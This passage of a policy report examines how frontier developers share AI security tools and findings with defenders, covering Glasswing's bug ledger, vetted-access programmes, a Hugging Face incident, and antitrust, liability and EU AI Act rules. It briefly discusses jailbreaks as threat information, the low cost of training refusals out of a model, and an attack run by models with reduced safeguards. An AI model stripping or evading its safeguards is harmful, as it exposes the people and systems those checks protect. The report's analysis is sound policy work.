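OpenAI's scheme is easier for a small group to enter, since anyone can apply. But VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* lists firms such as Bank of America, BlackRock and Cisco as participants. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names*, also mentions security researchers and software security groups. For Glasswing, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on any one of most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to ration a scarce and dangerous tool, but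 it means that few small organisations qualify unless a great many others depend on their code. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, and Glasswing's 200 partners are at most about one in a thousand of them.

Small open-source projects mostly experience Glasswing by receiving its bug reports. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source software, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analysed the edition of 2 November. Anthropic counted 37,966 findings but had listed only 7,349 individually. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks these down:

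| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to the maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate of another finding | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

Between early September and early November, the total grew by nearly 12,000 and the number of fixes by 15. These figures make Glasswing look worse than it is. VulnCheck itself traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, which therefore probably misses some repairs. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and patch quietly. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, but outsiders can't tell how many they repaired.

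The reports can burden volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had assessed or published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor and nine were still open. One project is weak evidence about the rest, but this result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are genuine. Anthropic has said that it lacks the people to check everything, and in October it introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request findings and check them themselves. This gets reports out faster, but it leaves the maintainers short of reviewers instead.

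Paying reviewers would be fairly cheap. If a skilled engineer works 1,800 hours a year, costs $150,000 and needs two hours per report, which is only a guess, checking the 4,866 outstanding reports would take 5.4 years and cost about $800,000. Checking all 37,966 findings would cost about $6.3 million. Writing and testing the fixes would cost more. Anthropic promised far larger sums at Glasswing's launch: up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in direct donations to open-source security groups. The credits can pay for a model to draft patches but not for a maintainer to read them. Unlike small developers that need a finished classifier, maintainers already have more findings than they can use and are short of staff.

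OpenAI's results with Mozilla show that a recipient with staff can act quickly on a frontier developer's findings. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest security model found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as highly severe. OpenAI supplied evidence and a reproducible test for each, and Mozilla began releasing fixes soon afterwards. Firefox is open source, but Mozilla employs engineers to maintain it. Few volunteer projects could have handled 81 serious reports, however well OpenAI had documented them.

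### Vetted access or a model of one's own

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says defenders need capable models they can run themselves. He told Fortune that a company under attack can't rely on tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that flag its account, and said, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, notes that Delangue's business is built on open models. The company takes a more moderate position in its own account. It advises defenders to have a vetted model ready on their own machines before an incident, and adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

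Frontier developers argue that giving everyone direct access to their best models is too dangerous. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, turned 948 known Linux flaws into working attacks, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first limited the model to a small number of approved customers because it could greatly strengthen criminals' attacks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). OpenAI does not expect identity checks to stop all misuse. In June, Anthropic expected other developers to have comparable models within six to 12 months and thought they might release them without safeguards, so it sees vetting as a way for defenders to get ahead.

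Enrolling in Anthropic's programme before July would have helped Hugging Face somewhat. The programme then covered Opus but not Fable, so Opus would probably have analysed more of the log. Enrolling during the attack would probably have helped less. If Hugging Face had applied on Monday 13 July and Anthropic had taken seven business days, the answer would have come on 22 July, six days after Hugging Face published its findings. Approval can be quicker, though a company in the middle of an intrusion could hardly plan on that. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Anthropic's safeguards blocked in the morning and its verification programme approved that afternoon.

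Even if approval had come quickly, Hugging Face would have had to send a log full of live credentials to an outside company that retains data. That company might have been OpenAI, whose own models had carried out the attack, although nobody at Hugging Face knew that yet.

Hosted access can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the defender. The US government's restrictions on Fable 5 had ended only nine days before the attack began. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter against the restrictions, organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. Open weights on a company's own server would have kept working, unless the government had banned them. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) concludes that an American ban on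 Chinese models would have stopped an American company from defending itself. That is slightly overstated, because Hugging Face could have tried an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b, though it might well have got worse results.

Vetting customers could not have prevented the attack, because the models were running inside OpenAI with their safeguards deliberately reduced. The hosted models' refusals also kept nothing from attackers, at least for this task, because GLM-5.2 could analyse the log and anyone can download that model. The severity scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic drafted with Glasswing partners follows the same logic. Developers could therefore relax their safeguards for explaining past attacks and keep strict vetting for writing new ones. This distinction is imperfect, since an intruder can also use an explanation to repair failed code, but it would have spared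 Hugging Face most of its trouble. The case for vetting is much stronger for GPT-6 Cyber's ability to write attacks, because a closed model may be much better at this than the models criminals can download.

Verification programmes miss some defenders. Many small organisations will first hear of these programmes on the day of an attack. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over its access, which probably rules out the Chinese open-weight builders. Small companies often leave security to contractors, whose access is restricted. OpenAI lets a contractor's staff examine a client's systems with explicit permission, but the contractor can't pass the access on. Since October, Anthropic has accepted applications from contractors that deliver finished reports or patches to clients, but not yet from those that supply products for clients to operate themselves.

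Some defenders also can't run their own model. Hugging Face has its own processors and engineers who know how to use them. A reader of its disclosure asked whether smaller teams could manage with a much smaller model or would need a server with eight top-end processors. Another replied that four compact desktop machines were enough for GLM-5.2, though neither offered a test. Renting a large server would be affordable. At an assumed $50 an hour, two days of analysis would cost $2,400. It is harder to find somebody who can set up the model during an intrusion and notice when its analysis is wrong. An ISAC could keep a model running for its members, much as MS-ISAC runs domain blocking for its own.

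Anthropic has proposed a third arrangement, in which defenders receive a strong model's results without access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that misuse is riskiest when a person can steer the model directly. In Anthropic's Claude Security product, Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer can't ask it to write an attack. This arrangement suits small organisations because it requires less expertise. A similar tool could turn an attack log into a timeline. However, Claude Security was open only to Anthropic's enterprise customers in August. Responders also often have to ask questions that the maker of a fixed tool did not foresee.

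### What the industry has promised and delivered

On 27 July, three days after the industry letter defending open weights, Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) lists Hugging Face, Cisco, Cloudflare, IBM and Red Hat among the founders. They intend to build and share open AI tools for security that defenders can trust and control, which is close to what Delangue asked for.

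An open letter on collective cyber defence appeared on OpenAI's website a month later. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) counted more than 100 signatories on 27 August, and TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* later counted more than 150, including Google, Microsoft, several large banks and Hugging Face. In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories ask frontier developers for model access, significant funding, training and hands-on help, particularly for poorly funded operators of essential services. They ask governments to pay for cyber defence and speed up trusted access programmes. Hugging Face and the companies whose models had refused its requests could both sign because the letter does not specify whether defenders should run their own models or apply for access to someone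 else's. It sets no deadlines and commits nobody to a specific amount of funding.

| | Delivered by early December 2026 | Still a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Open Secure AI Alliance | A list of members and a mission; no public sign of a joint tool | Open security tools that defenders control |
| Letter on collective cyber defence | More than 150 signatures | Everything the signatories ask for |
| OpenAI | Trusted Access for Hugging Face; GPT-6 Cyber for its first approved customers; the Firefox reports | GPT-6 Cyber for the rest of the Red tier; most or all of $1 billion in credits for defenders |
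| Anthropic | Three-tier verification; Mythos scans for enterprise customers; a scanner for open-source maintainers | Access for makers of security products; most or all of $35 million in credits for open-source security |

Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*, reported OpenAI's $1 billion offer on 4 September, a week after the letter. The offer is a hundred times the $10 million in credits OpenAI committed in April. The letter may have prompted the offer, but Anthropic announced its $35 million fund and its plans for wider verification on 21 August, before the letter. Both companies are giving credits for their own models. These credits cost them less than the face value and may turn recipients into customers.

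The signatories say that hospitals, water utilities, local governments and open-source maintainers most need help. They do not mention small AI developers, whose trained models are also a target for criminals. In July, the security company Sysdig reported ransomware, run by an AI agent, that targeted trained models on corporate networks. Such models are expensive to train, and their owners may have no second copy. A small developer can limit the damage from such an attack by keeping an offline backup of its weights, which requires no one's approval.

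## What the law allows and punishes: antitrust, liability and the EU AI Act

Before a frontier developer sends a start-up a warning or a tool, its lawyers will ask whether the developer could be sued or fined for doing so. In the United States, the main protection for such exchanges is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Congress wrote it to address attacks on computer systems, so it fits some AI warnings well but hardly fits others. It expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it again.

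### What the 2015 act protects

The act covers two kinds of information. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify an attack on a computer system or a weakness in one. A defensive measure is a tool or technique that detects, prevents or reduces such a threat. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets a company share either kind with another company or the federal government, regardless of other laws.

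*Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, 2024) explains which protections apply to each route.

| Protection | Company to company | Company to federal government |
|---|---|---|
| No lawsuits over sharing or receiving the information | Yes | Yes, through Homeland Security's channel and a few other approved routes |
| Exemption from antitrust law | Yes | Concerns exchanges between companies |
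| Exemption from public-records requests | Only once the information reaches a government | Yes |
| Regulators may not use the information against companies' lawful activities | Only once the information reaches a government | Yes, though it may inform new cybersecurity rules |

To qualify, the sender must have a cybersecurity purpose and remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. Both sides must protect the information from unauthorised access. The recipient must also obey any lawful limits the sender sets, so a frontier developer could require the start-up to use a warning only for repairs.

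The act leaves existing contracts in force, according to the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*. It therefore doesn't help a researcher whose confidentiality agreement with one developer forbids warning another. A company that shares information outside the act isn't automatically breaking the law, but it has to rely on ordinary law.

### An address, a jailbreak and a biology finding

The table uses three things a frontier developer might send a small one to show where the protection ends. The jailbreak has three rows because whether sharing it is protected depends on what it unlocks.

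| What the developer sends | Does the 2015 act protect it? |
|---|---|
| The network address of someone attacking its servers | Yes |
| A jailbreak that makes an AI agent hand over a company's files | Probably |
| A jailbreak that unlocks help with hacking | Arguably |
| A jailbreak that unlocks help with biological weapons | Doubtful |
| A finding that a model can help somebody grow a pathogen | Almost certainly not |

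The address is the easy case because the government's guidance gives a nearly identical example, in which a company reports an address that is probing its website for an unpatched flaw. The sender can keep the attacker's address but must delete, say, the name of an unrelated customer in the same log. The answer changes if the person at that address only asked a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, because the definitions published in the U.S. Code (2017) describe a cybersecurity threat as an action that could harm an information system or the data in it. Merely breaking a consumer service's terms of use does not count.

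The words relevant to the jailbreak are "a method of defeating a security control", which the act lists among the indicators. A security control protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. A safeguard that stops an agent from leaking files clearly does this. So does a safeguard against hacking requests, because it protects other people's information systems and the definition does not require the system to belong to the developer. But a refusal to explain how to grow a pathogen protects people rather than information systems. A lawyer could argue that any jailbreak damages the model's integrity by making the software do what its operator forbids. That reading is possible, but a cautious company would not want to be the first to test it in court.

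CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) confirms that the act covers AI-related information only if it meets one of the two definitions. A finding about a model's biological capabilities meets neither, because it doesn't describe an attack or a broken security control. Capabilities of concern, one of the three categories of information that Frontier Model Forum members exchange, therefore fall largely outside the act. The same test applies to tools, so a classifier that blocks hacking requests is plausibly a defensive measure, but one that blocks biology requests probably isn't.

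The act does not mention AI, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that some observers want Congress to widen the definitions. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the current wording could cover much of what is needed for AI, but he would still add terms such as distillation attacks. These attacks are hard to fit under the current text because someone who copies a model by paying for its answers may have broken only the terms of use.

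### A law that keeps expiring

The act first lapsed at the end of September 2025. Six weeks later, Congress restored it until 30 January 2026 (Mondaq, *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015*, 2025). It lapsed again for a few days before Congress extended it to 30 September. The latest extension runs to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

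The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the act for ten years, but the Senate version would not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). The obstacle is Rand Paul, chair of the responsible Senate committee, who will support a long renewal only if it includes provisions to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. A change of committee leadership in 2027 could end the standoff, but that would come after the December deadline.

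A lapse in CISA 2015 does limited damage. Information that companies shared while the act was in force stays protected. The February renewal also applied retroactively to September 2025, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). The antitrust agencies stated in 2014, before the act existed, that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But a company deciding whether to share information during a lapse can't know whether Congress will renew the act retroactively.

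Daniel has not seen much change among organisations that already share. He thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged others from starting, and small AI developers would all be new to sharing.

### When cooperation becomes a restraint of trade

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, including those to fix prices, divide markets or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

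Warning a rival about a flaw carries little antitrust risk, as does giving a start-up a free classifier, since that helps a competitor. The risk grows when rivals agree on how to respond. Suppose three frontier developers learn that one jailbreak works on all their models. If they also agree to postpone their next releases until they have fixed it, a court could treat the agreement as a limit on output and refuse to consider its safety benefits. Felstead compares several ways of arranging such a pause. A company that pauses on its own initiative has made no agreement with its rivals, and companies that pause because a law requires it do not break antitrust law. An arrangement in which one auditor's finding against one company stops all the others is riskier, although the auditor's independence would help in court.

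Terms attached to a gift can cause similar antitrust problems. If the three developers jointly offered start-ups a classifier on condition that they never publish their weights, they would restrict rivals' products as well as protect them. A single donor would find that condition easier to defend. Developers that share safety findings should leave out planned release dates and prices, which rivals could use to avoid competing.

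Members of a useful pool also risk breaking antitrust law if they keep outsiders out. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news agency owned by its member newspapers, because its rules let members block competitors from joining. In 1985 the court held that expelling a company from a purchasing cooperative is automatically illegal only if the group has market power or controls something that competitors need. The Frontier Model Forum has a respectable reason for its strict admission rules, since working jailbreaks can leak. An excluded start-up would probably have to show that it can't compete without the warnings. Its case would grow stronger as the pool became more valuable, and the 2015 act would not protect the members, because its antitrust exemption does not permit boycotts.

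Felstead thinks that courts would probably uphold most safety cooperation, but that legal uncertainty still deters it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. A company can still ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan. Companies can also register a joint research project under a 1993 law, which guarantees that courts will judge the project under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Registration would suit shared red-teaming, but not an agreed pause.

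The Law Reform Institute has drafted a broader exemption, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, modelled on the one in the 2015 act. The May 2025 draft covers exchanges of "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" when the purpose is to prevent, investigate or reduce that risk. It would protect developers from antitrust claims for sharing the biology finding and for donating most tools, though the government could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead supports the proposal, and it would fill the largest gap in the 2015 act. However, it would not protect a donor whose tool failed, and how much it helped small developers would depend on which models counted as frontier models.

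### Meetings without the old protection

The 2015 act protects specific pieces of information, but companies also need to discuss problems before they can identify a specific address or file to share. From 2006, the Department of Homeland Security hosted these discussions through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which was exempt from the rules that make federal advisory bodies meet in public and open their records. The department closed the council in March 2025. According to FDD's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026), oil and gas leaders then refused to give the government the findings of a cybersecurity working group because they no longer knew what they could safely share.

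CIPAC's successor is ANCHOR-CI, a framework that CISA set up in mid-2026. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the new charter omits the liability protections that industry had valued most in CIPAC. Edwards lists four types of council under the framework, including one for industries that do not fit the traditional sectors. AI developers could conceivably form a council of that type. But if its members frankly discussed how far a model could help with a pathogen, they would not have CIPAC's protection or, in most cases, that of the 2015 act.

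### Recipients in other countries

American export controls apply to technical information as well as goods. A company may need a licence to send controlled information abroad or to show it to a foreign national inside the United States. Published information is generally exempt. A developer may therefore be free to publish a finding but need a licence to send it privately to one foreign developer, although private disclosure is much safer for a working jailbreak.

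Export controls on technology for developing intrusion software exclude vulnerability disclosure, meaning reports to the people responsible for fixing a flaw. The Commerce Department wrote this exclusion for software flaws, but a jailbreak report that contains attack code arguably qualifies. Reports about biology are harder to share because the rules separately control technology for producing certain pathogens. A red-team report that reproduces a model's detailed answers could contain controlled information. The sender can reduce this risk by describing the jailbreak and leaving out the answers.

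Whether sharing is legal also depends on the recipient. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, to its Entity List, so American companies need a licence to send it almost any technology that the export rules cover. The 2015 act might let them share threat indicators without one. It permits sharing with any private entity except a foreign power, a term that covers companies a foreign government directs and controls. In its guidance, the US government interprets the act as overriding conflicting federal laws. But that guidance does not have the force of law, and an American company would be wise to ask the Commerce Department before relying on it to warn a Chinese one.

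### How a warning changes the recipient's position

A person harmed through the misuse of a model could sue its developer for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. One well-known American test compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, calculated as the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

Suppose a start-up could spend $20,000 to repair its model and prevent a misuse that would do $5 million of damage. With no sign of a flaw, it reasonably estimates the chance of that misuse at 0.1% a year. The expected harm is $5,000, less than the cost of the repair, so leaving the model alone is not careless. If a frontier developer then warns the start-up that a known jailbreak works on its model, the chance it should foresee rises to 2% and the expected harm to $100,000. A start-up that does nothing after such a warning is in a much worse position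 in court than one that was never warned.

A dated email or red-team report can prove when a developer knew about a flaw in its model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that such a record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". But avoiding records is a poor defence, because a court can also decide that a careful developer would have tested its model. Repairing the flaw carries less legal risk than developers may expect, since American federal courts generally don't allow a repair made after an injury as proof of earlier negligence.

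The 2015 act creates no duty to act on a warning, according to the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability*, but a court could still find one under ordinary negligence law. Some small developers may therefore prefer not to receive warnings. A sender can make a warning more welcome by suggesting an affordable first step, and a written record that the developer took that step would help it in court.

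### When a donated tool fails

If a start-up installs a donated classifier that misses a dangerous request, and somebody is hurt, the start-up and the injured person might both blame the donor.

Open-source licences deal mainly with the first of these claims. The Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss-safeguard, supplies the software "as is", without a promise that it works. It also excludes most claims for damages, except where the law forbids this, as with deliberate or grossly negligent acts. A company that passes the software on may sell its own guarantee, but at its own risk. These disclaimers do not settle the injured person's claim, because that person never accepted the licence.

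Many American courts follow a rule that someone who takes on the job of protecting others, even for free, can be liable to them for doing it carelessly if the carelessness increased the danger or people relied on the work. A company that only publishes a classifier takes on very little responsibility, but a frontier developer that screens requests for 200 start-ups takes on much more, particularly if the start-ups drop their own checks because of it. The hosted services that suit the smallest developers best are therefore the riskiest for donors. A donor can reduce the risk by publishing the tool's error rates and agreeing in writing who reviews the tool's results. For an anti-hacking classifier, the 2015 act's bar on lawsuits over sharing a defensive measure might also help, but it is unclear whether the bar covers a claim that the tool didn't work.

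Europe will soon be stricter, because the EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to software put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless, and the maker can't exclude this liability by contract. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A nonprofit like ROOST has a good claim to that exemption, but a company that gives away a classifier to attract paying customers may not qualify. A start-up that builds an exempt classifier into a product it sells is liable for defects in the whole product, including the free part.

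### The dispute over immunity

Some in the industry have sought broader protection from liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill from the start, and a company spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI backed away from the bill after a public backlash.

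The main objection to immunity is that it removes the financial reason to make repairs. On the figures above, a start-up that faces $100,000 in expected damages has good reason to spend $20,000 on a repair. If the law removes the damages, the only remaining reasons to make the repair are conscience, reputation and pressure from regulators.

Fear of lawsuits also discourages developers from recording flaws and accepting warnings, as supporters of immunity can point out, but legislators could solve this problem with a much narrower protection. For example, they could stop plaintiffs from using a warning as evidence if the developer repaired the flaw within 30 days. A developer that ignored the warning would remain liable. The 2015 act already takes a similar approach, limiting how regulators use shared information without excusing companies for poor security. A narrow rule could also cover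 developers of every size, whereas the Illinois bill was about frontier AI and would probably have done little for a start-up.

### What the EU AI Act requires

American law mostly permits companies to share safety information, while the EU AI Act requires some of them to. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have applied since August 2025. The provider of such a model must normally give documentation to companies that build on it, so they understand what the model can and can't do.

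| Position under the Act | Main duties concerning the model |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Technical documentation for regulators, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content |
| The same, but under a free and open-source licence | Only the copyright policy and the summary |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk, open or closed | All four, plus evaluations, measures to reduce the risk, incident reports and cybersecurity |
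| Company that modifies a model substantially | A provider's duties, normally limited to the modification |
| Company that modifies a model slightly | None as a model provider |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify, which excludes many open-weight models.

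The exemption spares small builders paperwork, but it also weakens the transfer of safety information. A start-up that adapts a fully open model has no right under these rules to documentation from the original builder, although it depends on that builder's choices as much as any other customer does. The builder of a fully open model must provide this documentation only if the model carries systemic risk.

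### A small firm adapts an open-weight model

Take the company that adapts a model for hospital paperwork, and suppose that it sells the result in Europe. The original model has 32 billion parameters, and its builder trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the parameters times the tokens:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴.

That is below 10²⁵ operations, so the Act does not presume systemic risk. The company then trains the model further on 200 million tokens of hospital forms, which takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. If each processor performs 400 trillion operations a second and costs $4 an hour, this training costs about $110.

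Under guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission treats a modification as substantial when it takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The company used one 75,000th of that computation. To become the provider of a new model, it would have to train on five trillion tokens, which would cost about $2.7 million. Even then, it would only have to document its changes. Other parts of the Act may still apply to its product, depending on whether the product only fills in forms or helps decide who gets treatment.

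Before it starts, the company should also check whether the original builder has clearly excluded the European market. If so, the guidelines treat whoever brings a product containing the model to Europe as the model's provider. The company would then have a provider's duties for a model it did not train and may know little about.

The one-third rule protects small companies well, but it is based on how much computation a modification uses and doesn't account for how dangerous the result is. Training the refusals out of a model takes a tiny fraction of the original computation, so someone who did this and published the result would normally stay below the threshold. The rule also means that the hospital company has no legal duty as a model provider to test whether its own training weakened the safeguards. It should run that test anyway, because the product and negligence rules would still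 apply if a patient were harmed.

### Relying on a model already shown to be safe

Providers can follow the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document also published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It lets small and medium-sized companies comply in simpler ways, including exemption from some reporting. The Act itself gives these companies priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under an authority's supervision.

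A provider can also skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise expects for a particular risk if its new model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model on that risk. The reference model must normally have been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must introduce no materially different way for the harm to occur, and must score no higher than the reference model on tests of the relevant dangerous abilities. It must also have no known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would be likely to increase the risk.

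The provider must know the reference model well, including its design, abilities and safeguards. Under the Code, a provider is assumed to have this knowledge if it built the reference model itself. A company relying on another developer's model needs that developer's cooperation, because published weights don't show the risk assessment or the safeguards around a hosted version. Large developers can therefore use the rule for each new version of their own models, but a smaller builder can use it only if a larger one shares its records.

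Few small developers will need it, because a company would generally have to use at least a third of 10²⁵ operations to become the provider of a modified model with systemic risk. That much computing would cost about $9 million at the prices above. The most likely beneficiaries are medium-sized open-weight builders that continue training another company's large model. Access to the original builder's test results could save them from having to arrange and pay for an outside evaluation.
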